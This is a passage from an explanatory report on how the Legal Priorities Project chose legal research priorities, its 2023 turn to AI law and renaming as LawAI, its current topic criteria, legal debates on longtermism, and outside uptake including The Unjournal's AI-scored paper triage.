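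Forecasters also need to know how judges and officials will read a law. Judges tend to give a word its ordinary meaning, so Martínez and Winter propose "ex ante ordinary meaning analysis", which tests important terms on readers before lawmakers adopt them. Researchers ask laypeople or experts what a term covers, both in the abstract and in concrete scenarios, and drafters can revise the wording if the answers differ from what they intended. The results might show that a statute on "existential risk" needs examples or a minimum level of harm to keep readers from applying the term to lesser dangers, or that the statute should state that unlikely events count.

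Bliss reports that the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires federal agencies to assess and mitigate existential risk, which it defines by the potential for human extinction. An agency that followed this definition could ignore the risk of a permanent surveillance state, which the agenda counts as existential. Because the Act defines "existential risk", the term's ordinary meaning matters less there, but readers could still disagree about whether "potential" includes a one-in-a-million chance. Researchers could survey a few hundred people on that question within weeks, much sooner than they could check a forecast of the Act's effect on extinction.

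## How did the approach lead to AI law, and who else has used it?

In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project was still working on several problems, including protection for future generations, lawsuits to reduce biological risk and the governance of AI. Daniel Bertram wrote a new agenda chapter on extreme climate change, which had been on the launch list but was left out of the 2021 agenda. In its report on the year, posted in May 2023, the project announced that AI would become central to its research.

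### Five reasons for the move

The staff listed five developments behind the change. They did not sort them by importance, neglectedness and tractability, so the right-hand column below is this report's interpretation.

| Development | Factor it mainly affects |
|---|---|
| Experts expected transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) much sooner | None directly |
| Legal academics and policymakers took AI more seriously after ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Raises the tractability of AI law, lowers its neglectedness |
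| Researchers increasingly agreed on useful measures, such as safety evaluations and controls on computing power | Raises the tractability of AI law |
| The same academics and policymakers grew wary of longtermism after the FTX exchange collapsed | Lowers the tractability of openly longtermist work |
| The project expected diminishing returns from more work on general protection for future generations | Lowers the neglectedness of that work |

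The first reason fits the formula badly because the formula has no term for timing. The earlier arrival of transformative AI does not in itself make a catastrophe worse, but it leaves less time for slow work to have an effect. To illustrate with invented figures, if transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, a research programme that needs twelve years to change policy has about a 54% chance of finishing before it arrives. If the yearly chance is 15%, the programme's chance falls to 14%, while the chance for a report that needs only one year falls from 95% to 85%. Shorter timelines therefore affect priorities indirectly, by making slow routes to influence less tractable than quick ones. The staff admitted that they had not foreseen this change two and a half years earlier.

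The new attention to AI makes it easier to help officials who want to act, but it also means that more scholars will write on the subject, so each new article adds less. The staff did not discuss this drawback. They worried instead that some officials would recognise AI's power but not take seriously the problem of making it pursue the goals people intend, and would lock in harmful policies. That made it more valuable to prevent bad laws as well as to propose good ones.

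FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Its failure in November 2022 changed how lawyers and officials received longtermist arguments, though it had no bearing on whether those arguments were right. It also affected funding. According to the EA Forum's reference page *Institute for Law and AI*, the project had received nearly $1.2 million from the Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic arm, by July 2022, slightly more than the project spent in the whole year. The staff noted that some large donors had since cut back, but did not give this as a reason for turning to AI.

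The project said it had succeeded in showing that legal protection for future generations is common sense. But constitutions had increasingly mentioned future generations since before the project existed. Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler, writing on Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, found that 81 of 196 constitutions (41%) did so in 2021, and dated the trend to the early 1990s. That share is higher than the one-third that Martínez and Winter took from an earlier paper by Araújo and Koessler.

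The five reasons mostly concern where a small team of lawyers could still get something done. None of them shows that an AI catastrophe would be worse than the project had thought in 2021. The project had spent much of 2022 on internal reports to guide its priorities in AI and biosecurity, but its public account of the move doesn't include scores comparing the two.

### American law, specific measures and faster reports

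The project turned towards American law because, if transformative AI came soon, a laboratory in the United States would probably build it. The staff picked out several doctrines that could help or obstruct AI regulation. These included Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, and the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it makes rules of great economic or political significance. This choice partly answers the agenda's question about national and international law, but only while the leading laboratories stay in one country. The project kept some international work, including a paper arguing that states already have a legal duty to mitigate existential risk.

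The project also began to favour specific legal advice that AI companies and regulators could use soon over more theoretical work on AI governance. In its simplified theory of change for AI, the one main step for lawyers is to identify actions that might prevent a particular disaster, work out which of them the key actors should take, and establish which ones the law permits or requires. The project looked to other organisations for earlier steps, such as describing the disaster.

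The third choice was to write more reports and fewer journal articles, because a report reaches decision-makers sooner and can address their problem directly. The staff also cut back on what they called "field-building inspired research", which included their surveys of law professors. They still wanted to try forecasting and experiments with legal wording, but expected to spend most of their research time on fairly traditional analysis of actions that they or others had already judged promising. In the project's terms, this was a shift from meta-level to object-level research.

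### A new name

The change first appeared in the summer programme. The Legal Priorities Project's *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023* (2023) offered fellows $10,000 each to spend eight to twelve weeks researching how the law can reduce existential risks from AI. The project took its present name, LawAI, soon afterwards, probably between late November 2023 and early February 2024. A post listed on the EA Forum on 28 November still linked to the old website, but by 7 February the organisation was advertising its next fellowship as LawAI, "formerly the Legal Priorities Project".

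LawAI explains on its website, in *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, that it explored challenges from pandemic preparedness to institutional design and became convinced that AI was "the highest-priority legal challenge of our time". It also saw a clear gap in rigorous legal research on AI, which is an argument from neglectedness, though LawAI doesn't use the word. The decision to work exclusively on AI ended the cause neutrality that Bliss had observed, at least in daily practice. LawAI still has to choose between questions about AI, but it no longer compares AI with other causes such as pandemics.

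The project began 2023 with a core team of 6.7 full-time posts. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, the staff grew from 20 to 28 in 2025, and expenses were $5.1 million, nearly five times those of 2022.

Three teams now divide the research, and their reasons for choosing topics often resemble the old factors:

- The US Law and Policy team works on regulatory institutions and procedures, on computing power, and on liability and insurance. It considers computing power a promising target because regulators can detect and measure it more easily than data or algorithms, and because few companies control the supply. This is a claim about tractability.
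- The EU Law team works on the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It expects good research on the Act to matter beyond Europe through the Brussels effect. The 2021 agenda had treated that effect as an open question.
- The Legal Frontiers team develops new ideas, and in 2025 it had one workstream on AI agents and the rule of law and another on international regulatory institutions.

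By spring 2026 the list of workstreams in LawAI's *Research* also included a German AI Safety and Security Institute.

### How LawAI chooses topics now

Only the Legal Frontiers team has published a set of criteria. O'Keefe, Maas and Tay (2025), in *Future Frontiers for Research in Law and AI*, write that the team looks for law and policy proposals that are all of the following at once:

- anticipatory, meaning that they respond to a reasonable forecast of the challenges that further advances in AI will bring;
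- actionable, meaning that researchers can make progress on them even under significant uncertainty;
- accommodating, meaning that they suit a wide variety of worldviews and of possible paths for the technology;
- ambitious, meaning that they significantly reduce some of the largest risks from AI and also let society enjoy its benefits.

The three factors do not appear by name in this post, in the annual report or in LawAI's published operating principles. Ambition is close to importance, and actionability is close to tractability. Neglectedness is not one of the criteria, but it is part of the team's plans. The team intends to hand over a workstream once other researchers can sustain it and then start a new one, just as a scholar who followed the formula would leave a question as it became crowded. Accommodation, which favours a proposal that looks good under many forecasts over one that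 looks best under a single forecast, has no counterpart among the three factors.

The bigger change is in how the criteria combine. In the original formula, enormous importance can make up for very low tractability. Under the new criteria, a proposal must pass all four, so one on which nobody can make progress fails, however important it is. But the new criteria cannot rank the proposals that pass. LawAI lists eight topics for future work without ranking them, including AI that governments develop themselves, the automation of legal work, and faster ways to close loopholes that AI systems find in the law.

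The case for internal deployment, another of the eight, follows the old reasoning, since the stakes are high and existing proposals leave a gap. Most proposals regulate an AI model only when people outside the company can use it, yet a model may pose substantial risks while its developer is still the only user. On technologies that defend against AI, by contrast, O'Keefe and colleagues concede that many of the most valuable contributions will come from entrepreneurs, engineers and funders, though lawyers may help by removing legal barriers.

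The post also shows how quickly an estimate of tractability can become outdated. In early 2023 the project had cited growing agreement on the governance of computing power as one reason to move to AI. Several proposals at the time would have required official approval for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. By July 2025 O'Keefe and colleagues thought that decentralised training and reasoning models had cast "serious doubts" on such schemes, because developers might need less computing power in one place. Even so, they suggest studying licences for driving, hunting and legal practice, which most people respect although governments can hardly prevent violations in advance.

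For 2026, LawAI chose to emphasise "radical optionality", meaning research and policy that keep choices open while the course of AI remains uncertain. Christoph Winter, still its director, says that governments may stifle innovation if they act too early and may lose control if they act too late. The proposed solution is to prepare, for instance by giving regulators the power to collect information or arranging in advance to bring in technical experts during a crisis. Whether preparing might be wiser than regulating immediately was an open question in the 2021 agenda, but LawAI now works on the assumption that it is.

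### Forum readers and thesis writers

The approach's first audience was the effective altruism movement. On the EA Forum, the post introducing the project received 13 comments and 179 points from voters, while the agenda received 4 comments and 58 points. One reader was glad that the agenda was accessible to people unfamiliar with the movement's ideas. The readers who asked about nuclear war or quoted the passages on animal law discussed which subjects belonged on the list, but did not question whether scholars should make one.

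In January 2022 the student organiser of a university group on effective altruism and law used the agenda to make a list of thesis questions. Every student there had to write a term paper to graduate, so working on a better question would take no extra effort. The organiser copied or reworded questions mainly from the agenda and from Effective Thesis, an organisation that helps students choose socially useful topics. The list covers subjects such as AI, dangerous pathogens and fish welfare, and includes the agenda's questions on meta-research.

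This is the clearest example of someone using the agenda for its stated purpose, but the student treated it as a set of options to choose from. The list is unranked and comes with advice to pick questions that suit the reader's skills, interests or plans and ignore the rest. Personal interest, which the method was meant to replace as a starting point, can therefore still decide the final choice. That may be sensible for a term paper, since students are unlikely to write a useful one on a topic that bores them.

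Effective Thesis' *Law*, a guide for students, argues more generally that legal theses can do a great deal of good. Its main example is Raphael Lemkin, who analysed patterns of state persecution and coined the word "genocide" in 1944, giving governments something definite to prohibit. Like the 1890 article on privacy, this example was chosen in hindsight.

### Lawyers debate longtermism

Legal academics engaged with the project's ideas most visibly in August 2022, when Verfassungsblog ran a symposium of sixteen posts on longtermism and the law. It grew out of a conference the project organised that June with Amal Sethi of the University of Hamburg, a former participant in its summer fellowship. The project counts five of the posts among its own publications, so the symposium was only partly an outside response.

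The posts focus more on what the law owes the future than on how scholars should choose questions. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield come closest to the method, though they don't use its terms. They argue that writers on antitrust have paid too little attention to computing power, even though it is a key input to AI and has advantages for detecting and remedying abuses. These claims concern neglectedness, importance and tractability, respectively.

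Other contributors raise difficulties that the three factors leave out. Daniel Bertram, who also wrote the agenda's climate chapter, asks in Verfassungsblog's *Extratemporal Jurisdiction* (2022) when a court may legitimately rule on harm to the future. Bertram argues that judges should normally hold back, because elected legislators and governments are better placed to speculate about distant events. But a court should step in when something credibly threatens future people's ability to make democratic choices, as severe climate change or some uses of advanced AI might. A government's failure to prepare for pandemics would not by itself justify stepping in.

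This matters for the agenda's question about whether to focus on judges or on the executive. If judges agreed with Bertram and refused to hear most cases, a scholar could record that as low tractability. But if judges were eager to intervene, courts would score well on all three factors even though Bertram's objection would still apply, so the scholar has to consider legitimacy separately when comparing courts with the executive.

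Christoph Bublitz and Christoph Winter are more hopeful about courts. In Verfassungsblog's *In Dubio Pro Futura* (2022), they propose that when the law allows several equally acceptable answers, judges should choose the one most favourable to humanity's long-term future. Though not replying to Bertram, they answer a related worry that such a rule would bring irrelevant considerations into legal reasoning. They argue that the rule would apply only when no other legal rule settles the case. Neither side then has a firm right to win, so the rule deprives the loser of nothing. They also argue that an open rule is better than a hidden influence, since something outside the law must decide the case anyway, possibly the judge's politics or even the time of day.

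The argument works only if the law leaves some cases unsettled. Bublitz and Winter acknowledge that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied this, though they think practising lawyers widely accept it. Judges would also need to know which answer is better for the future. Bublitz and Winter suggest an expert council to advise them and, until one exists, bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

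Gareth Davies argues in *Solidarity Across Time* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that lasting solutions are not always best, because obligations between generations run both ways. If people today keep good options open, their descendants will probably be richer and better equipped, and can fairly bear some of the cost. A cheap stopgap, such as reflecting a little sunlight away from the Earth, may then be fairer than an expensive permanent solution. Anyone who accepts this would rank legal research on temporary measures higher than a strict longtermist might.

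A reader of Martínez and Winter's post on Verfassungsblog objected that laws to protect the future assume that later generations will share today's values. The reader pointed to homosexual relationships and drugs, where social attitudes changed before the law did. Martínez and Winter did not reply below the post. Bertram's test partly answers the objection, since it protects later generations' ability to choose for themselves.

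### Uptake beyond the movement

The method has had little uptake outside effective altruism. Bliss, who had spent a year in residence at the project, described it in an established law journal, the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*. Martínez and Winter cite the agenda, but it is their own organisation's work. The National Academies reprinted two of the agenda's chapters for a webinar, which is better evidence of outside interest, although the reprinted material was mostly about AI and biology. The Legal Priorities Project also reported that its research had informed the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which gather existing international obligations into one document.

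Other scholars have taken up LawAI's individual topics more than its method. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records that more than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields met in Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss AI agents that refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means, an idea that LawAI's researchers had developed. LawAI hosted the meeting, and scholars can find the topic interesting without having used the method to compare it with others.

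The most direct outside attempt to set priorities among works of legal scholarship comes from The Unjournal, which also has links to effective altruism. In December 2024 it proposed paying experts to evaluate important legal research in public, as it already does in economics, and named the 2021 agenda as one place to look for such work. It based its case on how American law journals select articles. Students with about two years of legal training make most of the decisions at the leading journals, and an assistant professor said they have many submissions to get through and sometimes read only the abstract.

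A law professor warned that legal scholarship may have less "ground truth" than economics, so evaluators from rival schools of interpretation might just repeat their disagreements. The Unjournal's answer was to break an article into claims that experts can check. Its example was Gabriel Weil's argument that American law should treat some AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Experts can assess whether the argument follows from precedent and, separately, whether it describes the dangers of AI accurately. This is a reasonable way to assess quality, but it helps less with assessing impact, and The Unjournal accepts that it is hard to predict what a judge or legislator will do with an article.

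Finding people was harder than answering the objection. Evaluators would receive about $450, and the assistant professor thought legal scholars would first have to believe "that anyone cares". The Unjournal explored the idea in 2025, then paused it because it had no senior legal scholar to lead the work.

In June 2026 it built a prototype that does part of the work automatically. The Unjournal's *Legal Scholarship Candidates* (2026) collects papers from law reviews and other sources, and an AI model scores how valuable an expert evaluation of each would be. The model considers four questions:

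1. Is the paper about catastrophic risk, AI safety, biosecurity, global health, animal welfare or the rule of law?
2. Might it sway judges, policymakers, regulators or campaign groups?
3. Does it improve on existing legal arguments or on the way institutions are designed?
4. Are its claims precise enough for an expert to check?

The first two questions resemble importance and tractability, but none of the four is about how many people already work on the subject. A paper on a heavily studied topic can therefore score as well as one on a topic nobody else has studied. The tool is also for choosing among papers that scholars have already written, whereas the agenda was meant to guide scholars before they began.

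The Unjournal warns that no one has yet calibrated the scores against human decisions, and asks readers to treat them as "rough triage, not verdicts". Visitors can also rate papers, and the developers plan to use those ratings to adjust the model. The ratings would show whether the model's scores match people's views on which papers deserve an evaluation, but not whether any court or ministry later uses the papers.
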